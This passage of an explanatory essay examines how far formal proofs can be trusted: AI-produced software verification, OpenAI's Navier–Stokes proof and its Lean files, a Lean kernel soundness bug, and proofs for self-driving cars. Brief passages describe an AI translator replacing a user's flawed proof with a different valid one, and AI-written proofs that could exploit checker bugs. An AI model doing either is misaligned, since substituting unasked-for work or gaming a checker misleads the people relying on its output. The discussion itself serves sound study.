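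Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test of this idea so far, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It proved that 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that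 the fuzz tests had missed.

The properties are much narrower than functional correctness. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could satisfy them, and so could one with a fault in a function that no fuzz test calls. The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Someone who uses the same library on an Intel laptop runs different machine code, and so must again assume that the compiler is correct.

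This narrowness also makes the specifications easier to trust. "It doesn't crash" needs little interpretation, and the fuzz tests existed before anyone wanted to prove anything about them, so Claude had little chance to pick a property that was easy to prove but useless. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, but people can read the fuzz tests and the model of Linux. Anthropic has published some of the material and invited others to check it.

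For more ambitious properties, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now writing the specification and the model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if customers believe that this writing still needs experts. But they rely mostly on other people's measurements. In one benchmark, leading AI models' specifications of existing systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

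A checker can accept a useless proof. In one example, researchers asked a model to translate the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible premise, the false step became a provable theorem. A checker rejects invalid proofs, as Kleppmann says, but this proof is valid. An expert who objects to the declaration of x has found an error that further checking would not reveal.

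### Which premises to suspect first

These records do not give a failure rate for verified software. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three prototypes, an average of about five each, but that does not predict how many the next verified system will have. The systems are not a random sample, and the number of faults found depends on how hard people looked. The searches took eight months for the distributed systems, six processor-years for CompCert and one weekend for lean-zip. The seL4 figures come from the kernel's developers, and the figures for libcrux from its critics. Many other verified systems have had no outside examination.

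The faults varied more in number than in location. People with very different interests found them mostly in small amounts of unverified code next to the verified part, less often in specifications and tools, and hardly ever in verified code that departed from its specification. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three prototypes, had no interface faults. Examiners may have searched the unverified code harder because they expected faults there. However, Yang and colleagues aimed Csmith mainly at the part of CompCert that turned out to be sound, and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol faults.

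This is a reason to start with different credences for different premises, instead of the equal 0.99 used for the braking system. Suppose a buyer assigns a credence of 0.80 to the premise that a new system's interface code does what the proof assumes, and 0.999 to the claim that the checked deduction is valid. An expert then raises an objection that is ten times as likely to arise if its target is false as if it is true. If the objection is to the interface code, the odds that the premise is true fall from 4:1 to 4:10, and the buyer's credence in it falls to 0.29. An equally strong objection to the deduction would lower the buyer's credence in its validity only to 0.99.

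The 0.80 is a guess, and the buyer can improve on it by testing before hearing from any expert. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the interface code, specifications and tools, which detected 13 of the 16 faults. If such tests have an 80% chance of finding a fault in the interface code when one exists, a clean result raises the 0.80 to about 0.95.

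## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean checker: what was proved and what was doubted

Proofs in pure mathematics don't involve disks, networks or processors, so they have no interface code, where examiners found most of the faults in verified software. A formal proof still needs a statement that means what people think it means and a checker that works. Mathematicians argued about both in 2026, especially after OpenAI proved in September that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also argued about whether Lean had checked the proof in OpenAI's paper or a different one.

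The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

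OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that, for every viscosity above zero, there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest at time 0 to unbounded speed at time 1 while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. About 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean, and the checker accepted it. John D. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper.

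The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its core shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − t), and its speed grows roughly in proportion to 1/√(1 − t). By a millionth of a time unit before the end, the speed has grown about a thousandfold, but the core's volume has shrunk about a billionfold. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core has only about a thousandth of the energy it started with.

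Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force f is set to whatever the other terms leave over. The hard part is keeping f smooth while the speed blows up, and the vortex alone leaves a remainder that becomes infinite. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how OpenAI's construction removes the infinite part. Rapid ripples around the core carry momentum, and their average effect cancels it. The ripples introduce smaller errors, which further ripples reduce, and an infinite series of these corrections leaves a smooth force.

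### Whether it is the right problem

The official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four options. In options A and B, smooth flows with no external force stay smooth forever. In options C and D, which allow a force, some flow breaks down. OpenAI proved C and D. That doesn't refute A or B, because flows may break down only when an external force acts on them.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett's report for *Scientific American*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agrees that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but says that the most important problem remains unsolved. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Diego Córdoba defends the version with a force, saying, "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force." He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing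 a way to design forces that cause blowup, so he had reason to think the forced problem worthwhile.

Familiar forces such as gravity would not produce this flow, although Córdoba is right that forces are everywhere. In a fluid of constant density, pressure can balance gravity exactly because gravity is the gradient of a potential. *Density of Forces Producing Navier--Stokes Blowup* (2026) notes that a fluid starting from rest moves only if the force is nonconservative, meaning that it is not such a gradient. OpenAI's force also has to match the leftovers of one particular flow at every point and moment.

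*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, a later paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), shows how much the construction depends on that force. It considers forces that are real analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. The values of such a function in one small ball determine its values throughout the surrounding region, whereas a function that is merely smooth can be zero throughout one region and non-zero next to it.

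OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about an axis inside its core. If the force were real analytic in space, the velocity would be too, so the symmetry would extend beyond the core and the asymmetric ripples could not exist. Constantin and colleagues prove that a symmetric flow with the same limits on its growth does not blow up. A force of zero is real analytic, so the argument also covers the unforced case.

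The theorem rules out unforced blowup for any construction with a symmetric core and the same growth limits. This is slightly narrower than Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never answer the question mathematicians care about, because someone might adapt the method by giving up one of those features. In a separate paper, OpenAI also proved that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up with no force. Mathematicians therefore know that blowup can happen with both viscosity and a force, and with neither, but not whether it can happen with viscosity alone.

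Silvestre and Córdoba do not disagree about any step of the proof, so their dispute gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The dispute matters to someone who read only the opening of OpenAI's announcement, which says that the dynamics of the equations can develop a singularity and mentions the force only later. A reader who took this to mean that a fluid can develop a singularity without that force should give up that belief, because the theorem never supported it.

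### Whether Lean checked the written proof

OpenAI published a paper and a set of Lean files. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the check doesn't show that every lemma in the paper is correct, because the AI that translates a written proof into Lean may replace the proof's reasoning.

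They demonstrate this with a school exercise, which is to prove that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance therefore showed that the theorem was true, but the user's proof was still wrong.

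Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean files and described two mismatches. One concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction and F has average zero. In the paper's Lemma 8.6, bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds on m + 5 derivatives of F.

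The written version is short enough to check by hand. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving for φ divides that size by a number that may be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|), and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|^m. This leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite, and the paper's bound is correct. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that needs one more derivative, which F has because it has derivatives of every order.

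The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper and the Lean files bound the same integral in different ways. The paper cites a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them and a different inequality. The Lean bound contains an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies in space, and the paper's bound does not follow directly from it.

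These mismatches do not affect the formal theorem, because Lean checked the proof in the files, and that proof reaches the conclusion by its own route. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But readers lose the assurance that a machine has checked each lemma as printed. Their confidence in a lemma then has to rest on human reading, as it would if there had been no machine check.

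They go too far in suggesting that the Lean check may offer no confidence in the written argument. Suppose a reader gives a new proof a 70% chance of being correct and thinks that, if it is flawed, its conclusion has a 50% chance of being true anyway. Learning that the conclusion is true raises the first figure to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50), or about 82%.

The rise in confidence is small if the reader already expected the theorem to be true, because they would then expect a true conclusion even from a flawed proof. It is larger for a result as unexpected as blowup was to many people.

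Their general argument is about computability. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If every such equation has a solution, n and r do not exist, and the remark refers to nothing. But one natural way to write the definition in Lean gives n the default value 0 when no such number exists, so Lean accepts the identity. A faithful translator would have to detect that n does not exist and refuse to translate the remark. No algorithm can do this for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

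This result is correct but has little bearing on any one paper. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but people still prove that particular programs do. A mathematician comparing Lemma 8.6 with its Lean counterpart needs to get only that comparison right. Practical failures are better evidence that faithful translation is hard. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one book it reported having formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error.

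Two other mathematicians, Lei and Ren, have since reworked the written Navier–Stokes argument into a two-part exposition, changing a few steps and claiming no original mathematics. They followed this with *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). Their work keeps the main idea of a collapsing vortex with ripples, so it isn't an independent route to the theorem, but reworking the proof at that length gave them many chances to find a fatal gap. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought no formal proof would ever be read and retold in this way.

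Some conclusions depend on the written paper being right, not just its main theorem. Constantin and colleagues took the properties of OpenAI's flow from statements in the paper and say they have not verified the construction. Their theorem about symmetric flows doesn't rely on those statements, but applying it to OpenAI's flow does. A serious error in one of the statements could therefore reopen that part of the argument about the force without affecting the Lean theorem.

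In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects more broadly that trusting a Lean certificate is basically an appeal to authority. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he doesn't think he knows them until he has studied them and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for a mathematician who wants to understand why fluids blow up, but if the authority is reliable, it is too strict for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

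### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Lean checker's reliability had come into question six weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

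The proof established nothing. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, traces its acceptance to two unrelated faults. One was in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that must approve every proof. It involved data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. When the kernel simplified such a type, it could drop a parameter that no part of the type used, and it then never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. An ill-formed expression there could produce a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

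Nanoda, Bailey's checker, did check that position. But Kumar used a week-old version that failed to verify a name in expressions that pick one component out of a structure, and it happened to accept the unchecked expression in Kumar's proof. Nanoda had already been fixed by then. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because it copied the kernel's treatment of these types.

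On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers posted a repair an hour later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda would have caught every one.

Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both should accept only about one in a million. That estimate is fair for honest mistakes, which aren't aimed at the checkers' faults. It fails when a person or an AI system keeps searching until both checkers accept a proof, because the search will find the rare flawed proofs that both wrongly accept. The Lean reference manual therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, alongside code that deliberately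 exploits bugs.

It is very unlikely that the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof found a fault in Lean instead of a proof. Lean's developers had repaired the Collatz fault more than a month earlier. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean files contain genuine estimates, some by methods that the paper does not use. A proof that exploited a contradiction would not have needed these estimates.

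### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October 2026, Lean began shipping with con-leche, a checker that has its own machine-checked proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that every Lean expression can be interpreted as a set in a way that makes all the accepted theorems true. No model makes a contradiction true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of one.

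At the end of July, Breitner had first asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have guaranteed each proof separately without requiring anyone to verify the whole checker, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche avoids that bookkeeping because its proof covers every run in advance. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads and uses fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

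One premise of the proof is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Con-leche also runs on a compiler and supporting code that nobody has fully verified. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a fault, so if both checkers accept a proof, a compiler fault is much less likely to be the reason.

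The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. This apparent circularity would be a serious problem if the kernel and con-leche were the only evidence for each other. But a fault in the kernel would make con-leche wrong only if con-leche's proof depended on that fault. A user who runs several checkers on a new theorem would therefore be misled only if something went wrong in two quite different places.

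Lean users can now run all the supplied checkers with one command. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. But one Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to projects that large.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's designers created much of the problem themselves. He admits that Isabelle has had similar bugs, but he objects that Lean's kernel has to deal with complicated data types directly. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, one of which Cohn used on VIPER, developers derive such types from a few basic principles outside the kernel. The derivations are laborious, but a mistake in them can't introduce a contradiction.

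Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs for other checkers to examine. He compares it to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. When he wrote on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura could point to faults that Selsam's search had found and that nanoda would have caught. Paulson may still be right about past practice, because those faults were found by a deliberate search and not in a proof that anyone had relied on. But past practice is weak evidence about the future, since few people searched for such errors before AI made it easy.

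Paulson's point about the kernel is harder to answer, and some of Breitner's work supports it. Before con-leche, Breitner wrote a tool that builds every kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This is the derivation that Paulson recommends. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel's logic. Con-leche instead addresses the problem by providing a proof for a complicated checker, which may deserve more trust than a simple checker without one.

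### Four questions about a claim "checked in Lean"

Even a perfect checker establishes only the statement it receives. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions that a reader should ask, especially when AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
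2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This reads "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version must require a, b and c to be positive. The error is easy to miss, and Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

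Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because a sound checker rejects every proof of a falsehood. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had corrected the zeros but accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat's argument for fourth powers would prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

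The Lean code often proves a weaker statement than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13%, whose code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI supplied the code to go with the papers and had never said that it covered every main result. Buzzard suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished.

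In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof, as reported, does not support that.

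Comparing statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding its Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a long, exact list, since most errors in one would make the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence for a statement if an error could make it easier to prove than the intended theorem.

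A wrong definition in a shared library can also affect every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

Checking whether a proof compiles can be difficult. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

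Code can compile without proving the theorem as stated. It may contain a placeholder where a proof should be, add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or use compiled code for a step that the kernel would normally check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this last practice is risky. Under Lean's logical definition, extracting one byte of text from an enormously distant position gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The kernel was not at fault, but anyone who trusted both results could prove that an empty string is not empty, and from there prove anything.

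The Lean manual describes a tool called comparator that deals with many of these problems. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file. The tool builds the untrusted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The person still has to write the statement correctly.

The remedy for kernel bugs is to run other checkers. In November 2026, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied all four questions to its authors' own website, which had 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the site had said they did without. In thirteen places, the site's own pages claimed more than the Lean files proved. This was the most common fault, and no checker could have found it.

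## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a driving theorem with disputed numbers

Mathematicians can check whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem by reading its definitions, but whether a rule for safe driving is right depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for driverless cars, with a proof that cars following the rules do not collide. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules need numbers, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and specialists disagree about them.

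Mobileye wanted a proof because road tests alone would take too long. A company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes no more than one death per billion hours, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put at a thousandth of the human rate. The company would have to start again after any change to the driving software.

No rule can keep a car out of every collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision. It bases this aim on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

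### Danger, proper response and blame

For each pair of cars, RSS defines one safe distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous when the cars are closer than both distances. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthwise but far enough apart sideways, so there is no danger until one drifts towards the other.

In a dangerous situation, each car must make a proper response, which depends on whether the lengthwise or sideways distance between the cars became unsafe last. If a car gets too close to the one ahead in its lane, it must brake at a set minimum rate or harder after a short response time. The car ahead must not brake harder than a set maximum. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so that car must stop moving sideways. A car that doesn't make its proper response is responsible for any resulting collision,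 but the other car must still take evasive action if it can do so without causing another collision.

The proof that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead uses induction over time. A collision cannot happen while the distance is safe, because the distance would have to become unsafe first. When the distance first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for a car that responds properly to stop in time. That car then either regains a safe distance or stops, in which case it must wait until the distance is safe before moving again. Either way, a new safe period begins and the same reasoning applies. When several cars are nearby, each one sets a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit.

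Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the longitudinal part in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that engineers have used for braking controllers.

### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

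or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming pessimistically that it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can also use.

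Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. If b_min is 6, the distance is

12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 39.1, or about 30 metres.

If the road is slippery and b_min is 3 m/s², the third term doubles to 112.7 and the distance rises to about 86 metres. The theorem is the same in both cases. If the rear car keeps a distance of 30 metres on the slippery road and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will still be travelling at about 18 metres per second when it hits the other, which will have almost stopped.

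The 86 metres depends on a difference in grip. If the slippery road limited both cars to 3, the formula would give only 21 metres, less than on the dry road. Setting a safe distance therefore requires knowing both how slippery the road is and whether the car ahead might have better grip.

### What "never cause an accident" means

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a self-driving car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is a detached claim, since it leaves out the numbers and the conditions on other drivers. It is also partly true by definition, because RSS holds a car responsible only if it failed to make its proper response.

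Suppose a car follows exactly 30 metres behind another on the dry road, and the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. The rear car brakes at 6, as the rules require, and hits the front car at about 7 metres per second. Under RSS, the front driver is responsible because they braked harder than the rules allow. That may be a defensible way to assign blame, but a passenger who took "never cause" to mean "never run into the car in front" would have been misled.

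Under RSS, some collisions are neither car's fault. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, the car behind may hit the stationary car despite having followed every rule, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was also keeping a safe distance.

If all road users followed the RSS rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions, regardless of how RSS assigns blame. But this result provides little assurance about a driverless car among people who don't know the RSS rules.

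### Objections from physics

The most detailed early criticism came from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the research, and Weast worked at Intel. The researchers had little reason to exaggerate the model's problems, so their objections are stronger evidence than the same objections from a competitor.

One of their objections was mathematical. The proof of the distance formula assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the stated result omits this condition. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains nearly 1.9 metres during its response time and the first moments of braking, before it becomes the slower of the two. With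 a smaller gap, the cars would collide before reaching their calculated stopping positions. This objection applied to the conditional claim itself, and Koopman and colleagues answered it by adding terms for such cases.

Their other objections are to the numbers that go into the theorem, not to the theorem itself. The formula treats braking as a fixed property of each car, but braking depends on friction, which varies with the tyres and the patch of road beneath them. In snow, the car ahead may brake on a cleared track while the one behind brakes on ice half a metre to the side.

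Slopes and bends also affect braking. A road that allows braking of 3 metres per second squared on the flat allows only about 2 on a 10% downhill slope, because gravity pulls the car forward. If the car ahead can still brake at 8, the safe distance grows from 86 to about 142 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. If they can supply 8 metres per second squared in total and turning uses 5, only √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2, is left for braking.

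Cars also vary in how hard they can brake. An owner may fit better brakes or tyres that let the front car brake harder than its manufacturer intended, while overheating or a splash from a puddle can weaken the brakes of the car behind. Sensor errors have no firm upper limit, so there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will make a short gap look safe.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. They assumed a response time of half a second and the worst case in each braking range. The symbol g stands for the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

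| Front car's braking | Rear car: 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car: 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car: 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| over 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

The last row has no upper limit on braking, so its worst case is a front car that stops instantly. A car that always allowed for the worst combination would stay 727 metres behind the one in front on a dry summer road.

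They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. One region might be flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove safety within each region using that region's worst-case values, and a separate part of the system estimates which region the car is in. On a near-freezing day, the car could assume it is in an icy region before crossing a bridge, even if no sensor had detected ice. This concentrates the uncertainty in whether the car has chosen the right region, but doesn't remove it.

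### Disputed facts and disputed choices

The developers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, had anticipated part of this criticism in 2017, when they wrote that the numbers could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. They also admitted that the choice of b_max trades soundness against usefulness, because a higher value makes a car ahead less likely to break the assumption but makes driving more defensive. They wanted regulators to set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about others.

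Mobileye now argues for separating perception from driving policy. Two people asked whether there is a car ahead will agree, so a perception error is a matter of fact. But they may disagree about whether to yield at a junction, and hindsight doesn't show which was reasonable beforehand. On a street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and it would block traffic. Mobileye concludes that regulators must define reasonable risk. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical study of RSS, similarly describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally *social*" and dependent on what a society accepts.

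The division is useful but too simple. Driving policy also depends on facts, such as how hard a given car can brake on a given road. A day at a test track can settle that just as well as it can settle a question about perception. Perception also involves choices, since someone has to decide how often a car may fail to see a pedestrian.

The value of b_max depends on both a fact, how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², and a choice, whether to ignore an event that rare. Suppose two specialists agree that it happens in one emergency stop in 10,000, but only one of them finds this acceptable. Their dispute gives no reason to revise the rate, so confidence in the premise should not change. It does bear on the assurance claim that the car is safe enough for public roads, which people who weigh the risk differently can reasonably reject while accepting every number in the proof. If a third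 specialist produces recordings showing that the true rate is one in 200, both should lower their confidence in the premise.

Other failures fall outside the guarantee. *Vision Zero* (2018), in which RSS's developers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua adapt it to help human drivers, lists hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs and acts of God. The paper assumes, without measuring, that these will occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, so that at least 99% of accidents would disappear if every car used the system. It adds that one accident per hundred dangerous situations would be a very bad result for a driverless car.

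For driverless cars, Mobileye uses two separate sensing systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). If each made a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But fog and heavy rain can impair cameras, radar and lidar together. If just 1% of the camera system's errors happened in weather that also made the other system fail, both would fail about once in 3 million hours. Whether the errors are independent is a factual question, and it could matter more than any dispute about b_max.

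### What the IEEE standard settles

Mobileye's request for agreed assumptions partly led to a standards committee. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, which sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when building a safety model. The standard is not specific to RSS. IEEE (2022) reports that Weast, who had chaired the working group for more than two years, stepped down that year. Francesca Favaro of Mobileye's rival Waymo became acting chair, and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary.

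A minimum list of assumptions makes it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient one, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, but it doesn't settle whether that limit should be 8 or 10 m/s². IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321, which gives developers ways to identify reasonably foreseeable values, update them as a situation changes and check the resulting behaviour. IEEE also approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

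The standard explicitly excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, so a company can follow it fully without answering the objection about sensors. The committee's agreement is good evidence that developers should consider an assumption, but much weaker evidence that a particular car on a particular road satisfies it.

### Changing the numbers while driving

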